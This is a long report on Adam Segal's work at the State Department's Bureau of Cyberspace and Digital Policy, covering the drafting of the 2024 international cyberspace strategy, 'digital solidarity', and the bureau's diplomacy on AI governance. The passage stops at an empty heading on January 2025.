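# Adam Segal at the State Department's Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy, 2023–2024

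## The bureau, the 2022 task force and Segal's appointment

Adam Segal is an American political scientist who works on cybersecurity, technology policy and China. He directs the Digital and Cyberspace Policy program at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a New York think tank. Between April 2023 and June 2024 he worked for the State Department as a senior advisor in its Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy, which conducts American diplomacy on cybersecurity, telecommunications and the internet. His job was to lead the development of the United States International Cyberspace and Digital Policy Strategy (the Strategy), which Secretary of State Antony Blinken released in May 2024.

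Segal worked on China and arms control before he turned to cyber policy. According to *Adam Segal*, a biography from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), he was an analyst for the China Project of the Union of Concerned Scientists before joining CFR, and wrote there about missile defense, nuclear weapons and Asian security. His first book, *Digital Dragon* (2003), is about high-technology companies in China. *Advantage* (2011) is about how American innovation could meet Asian competition, and *The Hacked World Order* (2016) is about how states fight, trade with and manipulate one another by digital means.

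CFR, founded in 1921, is a membership organization and research institute that publishes the journal *Foreign Affairs*. It has no affiliation with the US government and takes no institutional positions, so its scholars are responsible for what they write. People often move between such institutes and government. The department gets a specialist it could not quickly train, and the scholar helps make policy before returning to research. Robert Knake, a CFR fellow, launched the task force on cyberspace that Segal later directed, then left it for a government job. The task force's 2022 report, *Confronting Reality in Cyberspace* (Fick, Miscik et al.), explicitly recommended that the State Department borrow people from technology firms and academic institutions for short periods to work on cyber diplomacy.

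### Why the State Department created the bureau

The United States was early to cyber diplomacy. The State Department set up an office of the cyber coordinator in 2011, and other countries soon followed. In 2017 Secretary of State Rex Tillerson cut the office back. Fick and colleagues wrote that a reorganization eliminated it, while Powers, in *State Department launches new cyber bureau*, described a demotion. Demotion seems more accurate. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a department chart in *Cyber Diplomacy* (2024) that shows a coordinator's office until 2022, when all its positions moved to the new bureau. Either way, the country had no senior diplomat responsible only for cyberspace, at a time when Denmark had an ambassador to Silicon Valley, as Axios' *State Department kicks off new cyber diplomacy endeavor* (2022) noted.

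Of the remaining duties, the coordinator's office handled cybersecurity, a division of the economic bureau handled international telecommunications, and the human rights bureau worked on internet freedom. Nathaniel Fick, the first ambassador to head the new bureau, told The Washington Times (2023) that nobody had coordinated or elevated these issues before he arrived. He had an interest in saying so, but insiders had told CyberScoop much the same before he took the post.

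The department took three years to turn the proposal into a bureau. According to CyberScoop's *State Department's cyber bureau begins operations*, officials floated the idea to Congress in 2019 but did not try to launch the bureau until the last days of the first Trump administration. GAO objected in September 2020 that the department had not consulted other agencies, and in January 2021 that it had not used data to justify the plan. Under President Biden, the department consulted other agencies, including Defense, Commerce and Homeland Security, and reviewed its gaps in staff and skills.

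The bureau opened on 4 April 2022, with the career diplomat Jennifer Bachus in temporary charge. The department's launch statement, which HSToday reprinted, described its field as the national security challenges, economic opportunities and "implications for U.S. values" of digital technology. It had three policy units, whose staff numbers GAO later recorded:

- International Cyberspace Security (37 people) led talks with other governments on how states should behave in cyberspace.
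- International Information and Communications Policy (37 people) promoted competitive and secure networks, including 5G, and worked on licensing, sanctions and supply chains.
- Digital Freedom (six people) covered privacy, human rights and civic engagement online.

The last of these was much smaller than the other two. The bureau as a whole was not large either. GAO put its allocation at $18 million, for 92 positions, in fiscal year 2022 and $21 million in fiscal year 2023.

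In September 2022 the Senate confirmed Fick as the first ambassador-at-large for cyberspace and digital policy. An ambassador-at-large is responsible for a subject rather than for relations with one country. Fick had led Marines in Afghanistan and Iraq, written a best-selling memoir about it, run a Washington think tank, and then spent seven years as chief executive of the cybersecurity company Endgame. At his hearing a senator complained that the government kept adding senior cyber posts. Fick answered that the White House and the Pentagon already had a strong presence in the field and the State Department needed one too. The Hill's *Senate confirms first-ever cyber ambassador* quotes him as saying, "I believe that diplomacy should be our tool of first resort."

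Congress then wrote the bureau and the ambassador's post into law in the defense authorization act of December 2022. Politico Pro's *The State Department’s Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy* concluded that no later administration could reorganize the bureau or phase it out, but the 2025 reorganization contradicted this. The act also ordered an audit of American cyber diplomacy and gave the department special hiring authority.

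GAO published the audit in January 2024, while Segal was working on the Strategy. Its main finding was that having an ambassador in charge let the department meet higher-ranking officials abroad. In August 2023, for example, Fick led the American delegation to a G20 ministerial meeting on the digital economy in Bengaluru. Cyber issues had also gained standing inside the department, and fluency in them had become one of the criteria for choosing ambassadors. Much of the evidence for these gains came from State Department officials, including Fick, who told the auditors that the room was full for the cyber session at the 2023 conference of ambassadors. GAO also found that the department had addressed all eight of the reform practices it checked, such as having an implementation team and a recruitment plan. These practices show how well an agency manages a reorganization, but not whether other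 governments changed their behavior.

The auditors' main reservation concerned the division of responsibilities. Officials told them that roles in cyber policy were "deliberately shared" across the department, and that bureaus with a stake in the same issue sorted out responsibilities case by case. For instance, the Digital Freedom unit and the human rights bureau both worked on free speech online. The cyber bureau was to contribute expertise on technology policy, while the human rights bureau was to conduct diplomacy on internet freedom and fund civil society projects. Artificial intelligence was a further complication because in January 2023 the department had opened a separate office for a special envoy for critical and emerging technology, covering AI, biotechnology and quantum technology. The envoy's office reported to the deputy secretary through Fick, so he had a say over AI diplomacy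 from the start, but the office with the formal lead on it was outside his bureau.

### The 2022 task force

Fick and Segal had already worked together on CFR's task force on cybersecurity, which Fick chaired with Jami Miscik, a former head of analysis at the CIA. Segal took over from Knake as project director and wrote the report. The 25 members included executives from Google, Salesforce and Cloudflare, former intelligence officials, the political scientist Joseph Nye and the journalist Nicole Perlroth. The task force published the report in July 2022, a month after Biden nominated Fick and nine months before Segal joined the bureau.

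"The era of the global internet is over," the report begins. For thirty years, the task force's members argued, American governments had promoted a single open global network, believing that openness would favor democracies and that closed systems would fall behind. Neither had happened. China had learned to censor at scale, and Russia was building the means to cut its domestic network off. Democracies were restricting the network as well. Germany fined platforms that left up criminal content, and India shut the internet down more often than any other country. In a Council on Foreign Relations podcast from the same year, *The Future of Cybersecurity, With Jami Miscik and Adam Segal*, Segal said that most fragmentation so far concerned content, meaning what people in a given country can see. A growing part concerned data, as governments required companies to store it locally. In future it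 might reach the technical standards that allow networks to connect.

Some of the evidence for the slogan is mixed. Fick and colleagues cited 182 internet shutdowns in 34 countries in 2021, compared with 196 in 25 countries in 2018, so more governments were using the tactic but the number of shutdowns had fallen. They also thought the network was still valuable. They described it as the main artery of digital trade and wanted to keep as much of it open as they could among countries willing to accept common rules.

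Their recommendations fell into three groups, which Segal also set out under his own name in *A New U.S. Foreign Policy for Cyberspace*.

The first was a coalition of countries that would let data flow freely among themselves under agreed rules on privacy, government access and security. Its core would be a digital trade agreement, and members would also run a joint center against cybercrime and pay for networks in poorer countries that might otherwise buy Chinese equipment. Members would not have to be democracies. Segal argued on the podcast that Washington should stop judging which countries qualified as democracies and ask what legal safeguards they had for data. He had India in mind, which he thought the United States needed as a partner despite India's internet shutdowns. The proposal clearly resembles digital solidarity, the later theme of the Strategy.

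In its second group of recommendations, the task force urged the United States to disrupt hackers' operations earlier and hold governments responsible for criminals they shelter, because indictments and sanctions had done little. By 2019, police had arrested five of the more than fifty people indicted since the Obama administration. The task force also urged the United States to renounce destructive attacks on elections and the financial system, and to seek an understanding with China and Russia to keep cyber operations away from the systems that control nuclear weapons. The members expected such norms to do little to restrain adversaries and valued them more as a way to bind friendly countries together.

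The third group concerned the United States itself. Congress had passed no general privacy law, which weakened American arguments abroad, and the diplomatic service lacked expertise. The task force wanted every Foreign Service officer to spend time on digital and cyber topics.

In April 2022 the White House and some sixty other governments issued a Declaration for the Future of the Internet, which reaffirmed the ideal of a single open network. Shortly before Fick joined the administration, he and his colleagues publicly criticized the declaration. They agreed with its aims but pointed out that it contained no binding commitments and that Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa had not endorsed it.

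No member dissented, but two groups added views of their own. Nye, with Guillermo Christensen and Amy Zegart, thought the report could have gone further on norms, for example by proposing to protect the core infrastructure of the internet from attack. He argued that even rivals have a selfish interest in coordination, and added that it took two to three decades after Hiroshima to reach agreements on nuclear weapons. Neal Pollard, again with Christensen, qualified the finding that cybercrime threatens national security. In his view, most cybercrime does not endanger the country's territory or politics, and the danger comes from its growth in a fragmented internet where hostile governments can refuse to cooperate. CFR asks members to endorse only a report's "general policy thrust and judgments", so the lack of dissent is good evidence that Fick and Segal shared a broad position before either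 entered the bureau, but weaker evidence that they agreed on each proposal.

The task force said fairly little about AI. It expected language models to improve phishing emails and machine learning to help defenders find intruders and software flaws, but it left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more. It worried that although American leaders kept tight political control of cyber operations, greater reliance on automated systems could have unintended consequences. It also urged more research spending and joint testing of AI with Australia and Britain. None of the major recommendations in its summary dealt with rules for AI systems. On the podcast, Segal went a little further, saying that AI was part of a new stage of innovation in which he was less confident that Washington's old hands-off approach would work.

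### Segal joins the bureau

MeriTalk's *CDP Names Adam Segal as Cyber, Digital Policy Strategy Lead* (2023) reported the appointment on 24 April 2023. His title was senior advisor for international cyber and digital strategy policy, and he was the bureau's first hire under the special authority in the December 2022 act. He came to write a strategy the department needed. State Department officials told GAO that they had no single strategy for cyber diplomacy and worked from several, including the National Cybersecurity Strategy that the White House issued in March 2023.

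Segal kept his place at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). An April 2024 version of his staff page included the line "Adam Segal is on leave", and his weekly news column stops on 14 April 2023 in CFR's archive of his work. There is no public record of the leave's pay or conditions. He returned to the same chair and program.

He continued to live in New York and did the job mostly from there, travelling to Washington once a month. In an interview for the Hoover Institution (2025), he recalled that the bureau was a year old when he arrived and that people elsewhere in the department wanted to work there. Some of his colleagues were political appointees and some, like him, had come for a short time. Others had been in the field for 15 or 20 years, including people who had spent 15 years on undersea cables. He said he missed them but not the bureaucracy, and was still baffled that booking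 a trip was so complicated in a department whose staff travel so much for work.

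## Writing the Strategy and what it says

When Segal joined the bureau in April 2023, the State Department had eight months left to produce a strategy. Congress had set the deadline in the December 2022 act that also established the bureau in law. The department released the Strategy on 6 May 2024, more than four months late.

Congress had also settled much of the content. Under a requirement now in *Title 22* of the US Code, the department had to describe threats from foreign adversaries, plan its diplomacy on norms of responsible state behavior, review the alternative norms that other governments were proposing, and plan for cyber issues in mutual defense agreements. It had to make the strategy public but could add a classified annex. Under a neighboring section, the commitments American diplomats should seek from other countries include a promise not to restrict cross-border data flows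 or require local storage. Segal therefore had little freedom to drop the American objection to data localization, which later caused difficulty for the idea of digital solidarity.

### Drafting

Most public information about the drafting comes from Segal's January 2025 Hoover Institution interview with the China scholar Elizabeth Economy. He tried out early versions once in Singapore, with East and Southeast Asian partners, and once in Europe. He said they were "pretty receptive", which did not surprise him. He gave no example of a change they prompted.

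The interagency process was harder. Eighteen other agencies commented, and the comments from a single agency might come from 15 or 20 people. Segal recalled that at some point he could not remember why they were arguing about a word that no longer made a meaningful difference. He went to the Defense Department three times to discuss the text. By contrast, when he reads what China's Foreign Ministry publishes on cyberspace, he cannot tell whether the Chinese military had any say in it, so he does not know which positions to take seriously. Because so many people commented on the Strategy, an outsider cannot attribute particular sentences in it to Segal.

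Segal told Economy that any strategy has three audiences. Foreign governments and the American public learn what the United States intends to do and what it cares about most, and American agencies agree on what they are trying to accomplish. By his count, the United States had not published a government-wide strategy of this kind for over 12 years. HSToday identified the predecessor as the 2011 International Strategy for Cyberspace. In the meantime, agencies had written their own documents, including a Defense Department cyber strategy. Segal wished the department had started earlier, since the Biden administration had only about eight months left when the Strategy came out.

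### Three principles and four areas of action

The US State Department's *United States International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy* covers the next three to five years. Its central idea is digital solidarity, which the department defined as a willingness to work together on shared goals, help partners build capacity and support one another. It describes China as the broadest and most persistent cyber threat to American networks, and accuses Chinese hackers of placing themselves inside critical infrastructure so that they could disrupt it in a war. Three principles guide the response:

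- **An affirmative vision.** In an interview with Federal News Network, which covers the US government, Segal said the department did not want simply to counter Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. It wanted to convince other countries that they would benefit from a rights-respecting approach to technology. One example is Digital Invest, a program of the US Agency for International Development (USAID). Its partners used $8.45 million of public money to raise over $300 million for internet providers and digital finance in emerging markets.
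- **Security from the start.** Countries should build cybersecurity into their networks as they develop them, because adding it afterwards is harder. Ukraine moved government data to cloud services, which preserved essential information when Russian forces destroyed the facilities that held it.
- **The whole range of technology.** The 2011 strategy concentrated on the internet, according to Segal, while the new one runs from undersea cables to satellites. The department promised, for instance, to work through the UN's telecommunications agency to widen access to low-orbit satellite services, a field in which China plans a constellation of about 13,000 satellites.

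The department grouped its programs under four areas of action. The first is to build and maintain an open and secure digital ecosystem. In practice, this means persuading countries to buy trusted infrastructure and helping them pay for it. The department acknowledged that cost often decides what equipment a country buys, so warnings about Chinese suppliers are unlikely to be enough. Undersea cables carry more than 95 percent of the world's digital traffic. The United States, in partnership with Australia and Japan, provided over $22 million to help fund the East Micronesia Cable, which a Japanese firm was building.

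The second area is making partners' rules on data and digital technology compatible. In April 2022 the United States and eight partners, including Japan, Mexico and Singapore, launched the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules Forum. Companies can obtain a privacy certificate backed by the authorities, which makes it easier to move data between countries whose privacy laws differ.

The third area is norms of responsible state behavior. The UN General Assembly has endorsed eleven voluntary norms for peacetime, but the US State Department admitted that they "are not self-enforcing". The department tries to enforce them by gathering governments that will publicly blame the offender. In 2019, 27 countries pledged to hold states accountable in this way. The number reached 39 in July 2021, when NATO, the European Union and others condemned China's involvement in the hacking of Microsoft's Exchange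 email servers. The department also wanted a permanent UN forum, the Program of Action. In *State Cyber Plan for Digital Solidarity Tackles Tech Diplomacy* (2024), Segal told the trade publication GovCIO Media & Research that the forum would concentrate on carrying out norms that states had already agreed to.

The fourth area is to help partners strengthen their digital policy and cyber defenses, through training, legal advice and help after attacks.

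Most of these programs are older than the Strategy. Congress had partly asked for this by requiring a review of existing activities. The Strategy gave scattered work a common purpose that the agencies had agreed on, but it contains few new commitments for its length.

### Costa Rica and Albania

The department's best evidence for digital solidarity is its help to two small countries after serious cyberattacks. In Costa Rica, a year of repeated ransomware attacks, which lock files until the victim pays, disrupted health care, tax collection and customs, and led to a national emergency. The United States announced $25 million for hardware, software, licenses and technicians who would work alongside Costa Rican staff. It also helped the country's technology ministry set up a central security operations center to monitor government networks and respond to intrusions. Longer-term projects were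 to train local workers so that the country could eventually maintain its own defenses.

In July 2022 an attacker hit Albania's public networks with ransomware and data-destroying wiper malware. The prime minister asked for help, and the United States quickly sent technical teams. The American government and private companies attributed the attack to Iran. The State Department then coordinated a diplomatic response that included American sanctions and condemnations from NATO and the EU. The United States later provided over $50 million in assistance to help Albania's civilian and military agencies strengthen their networks.

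The cases support the department's claim that it can help a partner recover, but they are weaker evidence that solidarity prevents attacks. Albania suffered further, smaller attacks in 2023 and 2024, and the Strategy gives no way to tell whether they were smaller because of sanctions, better defenses or the attackers' own choices. The Albanian operation also began nine months before Segal joined the bureau, so he could draw on it as an example, but it did not result from his work.

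The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, described both cases as reactive. In *A New Future for Digital Solidarity?*, Julia Brock urged the United States to build such partnerships before an attack, particularly in Latin America and Southeast Asia. The department had similarly concluded that it needed money it could spend faster, and Congress had just created a dedicated fund for this. Segal told Federal News Network that officials had learned from the cases how much help countries need with incident response. A victim has to rebuild its networks and expel the attacker, so the FBI and the military's Cyber Command have a role as well as diplomats.

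### Where digital solidarity came from

The department took the phrase "digital solidarity" from Pablo Chavez, a former policy executive at Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft, and credited him in the strategy's first endnote. Chavez said on the podcast Tech'ed Up, in the episode *The Case for Digital Solidarity*, that he didn't know about the credit until a friend called after the release to ask if he had seen the note.

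*Toward Digital Solidarity* (Chavez 2022), an article on the website Lawfare, is mainly about cloud computing and France. The US Cloud Act of 2018 had given American law enforcement explicit authority to demand data that American companies store abroad. This worried French officials, and European policymakers discussed what would happen if American sanctions cut a European bank off from its cloud provider. France created a "Trusted Cloud" label for services to government and critical industries. The label required servers in France and European ownership of the company selling the service. The French cybersecurity agency later capped non-EU shareholders at 39 percent.

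Chavez thought some of these concerns were legitimate but that a closed system would raise costs and hold back European software companies, many of which rely on American infrastructure to grow. He proposed that Washington negotiate limits on its access to European data and that customers be able to move their data easily between providers. In return, European rules would accept servers in any participating country that met common standards. This bargain would have suited his former employers, but it would also have required concessions from the American government.

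Segal gave GovCIO Media & Research a broader and simpler explanation. He said digital solidarity meant helping countries build their digital ecosystems, aiding them when they suffer digital harm, and helping them build capacity. These correspond to the first, third and fourth areas of action. He left out the second, on data and regulation, where the United States wants partners to change their policies.

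The countries that digital solidarity was meant to include also changed. Chavez wrote about partnerships among "open, democratic, and rule-bound societies", but Segal told Federal News Network that digital solidarity was neither an alliance nor a matter of democracies versus authoritarian states. He had in mind countries such as Brazil, India and Indonesia, and expected to cooperate on some standards with governments that might be "backsliding". This was close to his 2022 position, when he argued against sorting countries by whether they were democracies. The State Department adopted less of Chavez's bargain. It promised to negotiate further agreements under the Cloud Act and to seek a "common understanding" on cloud services, but it named no new limits the United States would accept.

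The Strategy is also more hopeful than the task force report Segal wrote in 2022, which began with the claim that the global internet was over. The department still called for an open and interoperable internet, while conceding that governments were "closing and siloing" it. The department also presented the Declaration for the Future of the Internet, which the task force had criticized, as a success in building a coalition.

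Readers disagreed about how far the government had moved. The writer Akash Kapur, in *What Is Digital Solidarity, and Why Does the U.S. Want It?* (2024), found an optimism reminiscent of the internet's early years in the speech Blinken gave to launch the Strategy. Fang and Hwang (2024), in *Digital Solidarity in U.S. Foreign Policy*, a report for the think tank New America, quoted Kapur but thought that digital solidarity accepted a divided technological world. Both have a point, because the Strategy uses the language of a single open internet, but its methods, such as trusted suppliers and shared rules among willing countries, are much closer to those of the task force.

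### Sovereignty among allies

At the RSA Conference, a cybersecurity industry gathering in San Francisco, Blinken committed the United States "not to 'digital sovereignty' but 'digital solidarity'", according to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *Security Snippets*. Segal told GovCIO that digital solidarity was a counter to the digital sovereignty "that many authoritarian states are promoting". But many democracies promote it too. In the Strategy, the US State Department complained that "some of our close partners and allies" had embraced a digital sovereignty narrative. It promised to keep arguing against data localization, taxes on digital services, and fees that internet platforms would pay to network operators. Segal said one of the Strategy's aims was to push back against some European regulation.

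China uses its control of its network to censor its citizens, whereas a European government that taxes American platforms or wants hospital records kept on European servers may have no interest in censorship. Putting both kinds of policy under digital sovereignty made the contrast with solidarity clearer, but also made solidarity look like a request to keep markets open to American companies.

Defenders of European digital sovereignty make roughly that objection. In *The Practical Imperative of European Digital Sovereignty*, Virginia Tech's Tech4Humanity Lab argued that American dominance in digital technology mainly serves American economic and security interests, and that Europe can cooperate where its interests coincide with them. CSIS's *The Transatlantic Tech Clash* described how deeply Europe depends on American technology. When two European companies do business, at least one of them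 probably runs on an American company's infrastructure, and governments often rely on American cloud services for basic work. Washington could use this dependence as leverage.

Later events made the worry harder to dismiss. In August 2025 President Trump threatened additional tariffs on countries with digital taxes and regulations that he considered discriminatory. The European Commission, France and Germany were among those who criticized the threat as a violation of Europe's sovereignty, according to the Atlantic Council. The legal dispute that Chavez wanted to settle was still open in 2026. DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026) found that American and European laws on law enforcement access to data block each other, and that only a political agreement could resolve the conflict. Some now want solidarity without the United States. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Canada and Europe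 need to build a firewall against US tech coercion* proposed that Canada and Europe coordinate how they enforce technology rules and develop an independent, democratic digital ecosystem.

In reply, the Strategy points to the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, an arrangement for transferring personal data, and to a declaration by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development on safeguards when governments access private data. It also argues that data localization gives an impression of control but often harms growth and security. Ukraine is a strong example, because data stored only on a country's own territory is vulnerable to an invader. But that example does not address the fear that a foreign supplier might cut off service. Chavez's proposal to make data portable between providers, which the Strategy does not include, addresses that fear more directly.

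American practice also weakened the argument. In the notice for its event *What is Digital Solidarity?* (2024), George Washington University's data governance center observed that the Strategy appeared to conflict with American export controls on semiconductors and restrictions on sending data to certain countries. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, agreed with the 2022 task force that the lack of a general privacy law weakens the American case abroad. The State Department had conceded that its message depended partly on consistency at home, and it cited the White House's support for privacy legislation, but Congress did not pass any. Chavez said on Tech'ed Up that democracies had moved toward digital sovereignty for some legitimate reasons, and that the United States had adopted policies that fit the term, often for good reason. His position seems easier to defend than Segal's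 because it treats sovereignty as a matter of degree.

### Penalties and China

Brock wrote for CSIS that the Strategy contains no ideas for encouraging states to follow norms or for reprimanding those that break them, and no concrete steps for adapting digital diplomacy to the needs of different partners.

She overstated the case on penalties. The US State Department listed diplomatic isolation, law enforcement, operations against hackers and economic sanctions, and the Albanian case shows some of them in use. It added visa restrictions and export controls for companies that misuse commercial spyware. It also reminded adversaries that a cyberattack as serious as an armed attack could trigger mutual defense treaties with NATO members, Japan, South Korea and others.

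The Strategy does not specify which violation would bring which penalty. The department also offered partners aid without saying that the aid would depend on their respect for the norms. Congress had asked for a review of whether the government's tools had worked as deterrents, but the public text does not include one. Segal gave a discouraging assessment in the Hoover Institution interview, after he had left the government. He said sanctions on Chinese hacking companies are ineffective because many do no business with the United States or can set up a front company. He suggested that sanctions on more senior people might work better. He also thought the UN norm on critical infrastructure constrained China very little. It forbids interference in peacetime, so Beijing could argue that hackers who had entered a system without disrupting it had not interfered.

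Fang and Hwang argued that the department wrongly assumed in the Strategy that democracies make technology that respects rights and authoritarian states make technology intended to harm. They pointed out that American companies sell surveillance software to police at home, that Israeli authorities have used facial recognition on Palestinians, and that human rights groups have raised concerns about the Indian government's digital surveillance. They wanted Washington to judge technology by how it is used, regardless of who makes it, and to work with China on common standards.

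Parts of the Strategy already do the first of these. It criticizes "backsliding democracies" for misusing digital tools and cites a 2023 order that restricts the American government's use of commercial spyware. For telecommunications networks, however, its test is largely political. It says countries should avoid suppliers that an authoritarian government can control or influence without being checked by independent courts. The test is defensible as a security rule, since such a supplier might be unable to refuse an order to spy, but it does not show whether a particular product is abusive.

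Segal largely came to agree with the critics about talking to China. When Economy asked what he wished the Biden administration had done differently, he named earlier engagement with Beijing on cyber issues and called this "a critique of the strategy as well". Officials had doubted that such talks would achieve anything, especially after a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in early 2023. They avoided direct discussions with China on cyber issues for most of his time at the department.

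## The bureau's work on AI and the carrying out of the Strategy, 2023 to January 2025

The 2022 task force's report made no major recommendation on rules for AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT four months later, and by May 2024 the State Department was calling AI governance "increasingly central to American digital diplomacy".

The Strategy said AI might spread even faster than the internet had. Officials hoped it would improve health care, food security and disaster preparation, and help countries reach the UN's development goals. They listed more risks than benefits, warning that AI could worsen inequality and discrimination, invade privacy, help hackers and make authoritarian surveillance more effective. Governments and other groups were already using it to spread disinformation. Advanced chips and data centers also need so much energy that some countries may struggle to develop their own AI.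 Like the task force, officials thought AI could help both attackers and defenders in cyberspace. They added that hackers can attack AI systems themselves, such as by corrupting their data.

Narrow interests had often slowed earlier talks on digital policy, and officials warned that governments would not have "the luxury of time" with AI. They gave no timetable to support this, but the warning fits the administration's use of voluntary agreements, which are quick to conclude because nobody has to ratify or enforce them.

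The department also wanted governments to invest in the science needed to "measure, evaluate, and verify" advanced AI systems. This is probably its most important practical point about AI, because when a company promises to reduce the dangers of its system, outsiders need a way to find out how dangerous it is.

In his Hoover Institution interview, Segal explained how AI fitted into digital solidarity. He said it would not be good for the United States if the ten leading AI companies were all American, and that he wanted France, Britain and Australia to have strong AI systems too.

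### From company promises to the Hiroshima Code of Conduct

In July 2023 President Biden announced that seven leading AI companies had voluntarily committed to developing the technology safely, securely and transparently. Eight more companies, one of them foreign, joined in September.

The United States then took these promises to the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, which had begun its own work on AI at its Hiroshima summit in May. Japan led that process. The G7 issued the Hiroshima Code of Conduct on 30 October 2023, and Fick told senators two weeks later that it "draws heavily" on the companies' commitments. It contains eleven recommendations for organizations that develop advanced AI. They should, for example:

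- look for risks before and after they release a system, and reduce them
- report publicly what the system can do, where it fails and how people should use it
- protect it against hackers and insiders
- share information about incidents
- develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated content, where technically feasible.

The code is not binding. In their statement, the G7 leaders (2023) called on developers to commit to it and promised to review and update it as the technology changed. Monitoring followed slowly, as the timeline in the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Hiroshima AI Process* shows. In March 2024, G7 ministers asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) to develop monitoring tools, and the OECD launched its reporting framework in February 2025, after Biden had left office. According to the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, the framework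 was to monitor only organizations that chose to apply the code.

The code may have had more influence through European law. CSIS's *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct* reported that members of the European Parliament who helped draft the EU's AI Act said the code had directly inspired some sections. It cited the article on transparency for general-purpose models above a threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations as an example. The drafters were in a position to know, although they might have written similar rules without the code.

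### Bletchley, the executive order and military AI

In November 2023 the United States and 27 other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration at the British government's AI Safety Summit, which Fick attended. The declaration encourages developers of the most advanced AI to be transparent and accountable, but imposes no enforceable duties on them or on governments. The Strategy does not identify the agency that led for the United States.

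The American and British AI safety institutes later signed a memorandum on the science of measuring, evaluating and addressing AI risks. The memorandum addressed the department's call for better measurement more directly than the declarations did. It committed the two institutes to work together but required nothing of companies. The American institute was part of the Commerce Department, so the State Department was not the main agency involved.

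President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 was different in kind, because it gave federal agencies instructions. It told the State Department to strengthen American leadership on AI abroad. By May 2024 the department had several projects under way or planned:

- It was leading work with the US Agency for International Development (USAID) on a guide to using AI in poorer countries.
- It planned to head a task force of several agencies on detecting and labeling AI-generated content. One aim was to persuade governments to label their own authentic material.
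- It was working with the Department of Homeland Security and foreign partners on AI-related threats to critical infrastructure, including failures that nobody intended.
- With USAID, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and others, it was developing a framework for managing AI's risks to human rights, and a global research agenda.

The department was also seeking support for the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy. The declaration covers every military use of AI, whereas UN talks in Geneva dealt only with autonomous weapons. Countries that join endorse principles and best practices but do not sign a treaty. The State Department led the diplomacy, and the Strategy does not mention a separate role for the cyber bureau.

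### The bureau's share

Fick described the division of labor on AI at a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing in November 2023, published as *U.S. Leadership on Artificial Intelligence in an Era of Strategic Competition* (2024). The bureau and the office of the special envoy for critical and emerging technology, both of which he oversaw, handled AI diplomacy. USAID led on AI for development, and Matthew Graviss, the State Department's chief data and AI officer, was responsible for the department's own use of AI.

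In its 2025 testimony to Congress, GAO said that the envoy's office led on AI strategy. Bureau officials told GAO that their work overlapped with the envoy's where AI policy involved broader questions of internet governance. GAO also wrote that the envoy reported directly to the Secretary of State, which is hard to reconcile with Fick's testimony that he oversaw the office. Fick was describing his own job at the time, so his account is probably more reliable for 2023.

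The bureau therefore shared the work of AI diplomacy with others. Fick said his team worked to bring more companies into the voluntary commitments and to win wider support for the G7 code. He also told senators that a $15 million American commitment to AI projects for the UN's development goals had attracted several times as much private investment.

There is no public record of Segal negotiating any of the AI agreements that the Strategy describes. The bureau was using some of the Strategy's language well before the release. Fick told the senators that the United States needed an "affirmative vision" for technology, which became the Strategy's first principle six months later.

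### Talking to China

On 14 May 2024, eight days after the Strategy came out, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI. Officials from the National Security Council and the special envoy's office led the American delegation. GovCIO Media & Research reported that Fick told foreign journalists the two countries had to find ways to collaborate on AI "for the common good of humanity". He hoped the meeting would open a channel of communication. The governments announced no agreement.

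Segal mentioned this meeting when he told Economy that the administration should have engaged China on cyber issues sooner. He also recalled that Blinken, on a trip with Fick, had raised cyber issues in one of his last meetings with the Chinese, and that the two sides were supposed to continue the discussion. He seems to have remembered both contacts as happening after he left, but he was still at the bureau when the Geneva meeting took place.

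The Geneva talks started late, eight months before the administration ended, which left little time to turn a first conversation into regular contact. Earlier talks may not have changed China's behavior, and Segal did not claim that they would have.

### Priorities after the release

Segal said that after he left in June 2024 the bureau adopted a plan for carrying out the Strategy. Its public priorities were AI governance, trusted infrastructure and help for developing partners. He misremembered the Strategy as having been released in June, and thought the administration had only about six months to carry it out. It had eight and a half months, the last two and a half of them after Donald Trump won the election.

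The department published its Risk Management Profile for Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights. It also formed the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI with eight American technology companies. According to CSIS, the partners committed $100 million to promote responsible uses of AI for sustainable development.

Brock, writing for CSIS, took both as signs that the Strategy was already influencing American policy. That is doubtful for the human rights profile, because the department was developing such a framework before the Strategy came out. The partnership is better evidence of new activity, although the amount the partners pledged doesn't show what the money achieved.

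### The new fund and the bureau's other money

In April 2023, the month Segal joined the bureau, Fick was already discussing a dedicated technology aid fund with Congress. The Record's *State Department, Congress working on formal program for US cyber aid* quoted him as saying it had broad support in both parties. Congress created the Cyberspace, Digital Connectivity, and Related Technologies Fund that December and gave it $50 million in March 2024.

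Fick wanted the money because existing aid was slow and came with too many conditions on how to spend it. American diplomats reached Albania soon after the 2022 attack, but he said technical help took months to arrive. In The Record's *America's cyber ambassador on how to spend $50 million in foreign aid*, he said he preferred to do a few projects well. He would favor countries in regions such as Latin America and Africa that were partly aligned with the United States but might still be won over by Russia or China. Some of these countries were ready for training in AI governance, while others still needed basic internet connections.

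Segal told Economy that the bureau received $50 million from Congress, referring to the new fund. In September 2024 The Record's *State Department cyber bureau preps funding blitz aimed at boosting allies' defenses* reported that the bureau's foreign assistance accounts had grown from $17 million to over $90 million. That figure covers all the bureau's aid accounts, including the new fund. The rest came from the bureau's regular budget and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which gave the State Department $500 million for secure semiconductor supply chains and telecommunications. None of this money paid for the bureau's own running costs, which GAO put at about $24 million in fiscal year 2024, for 108 positions.

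The growth was large for the bureau but small compared with demand. Fick said foreign governments had asked for about $500 million in technology aid. The bureau planned to complete agreements worth almost $35 million by 1 October 2024. These would cover nine projects, including work on spyware, undersea cables and cloud security. As of late September, the new fund had not paid out any money.

### The four signposts in January 2025

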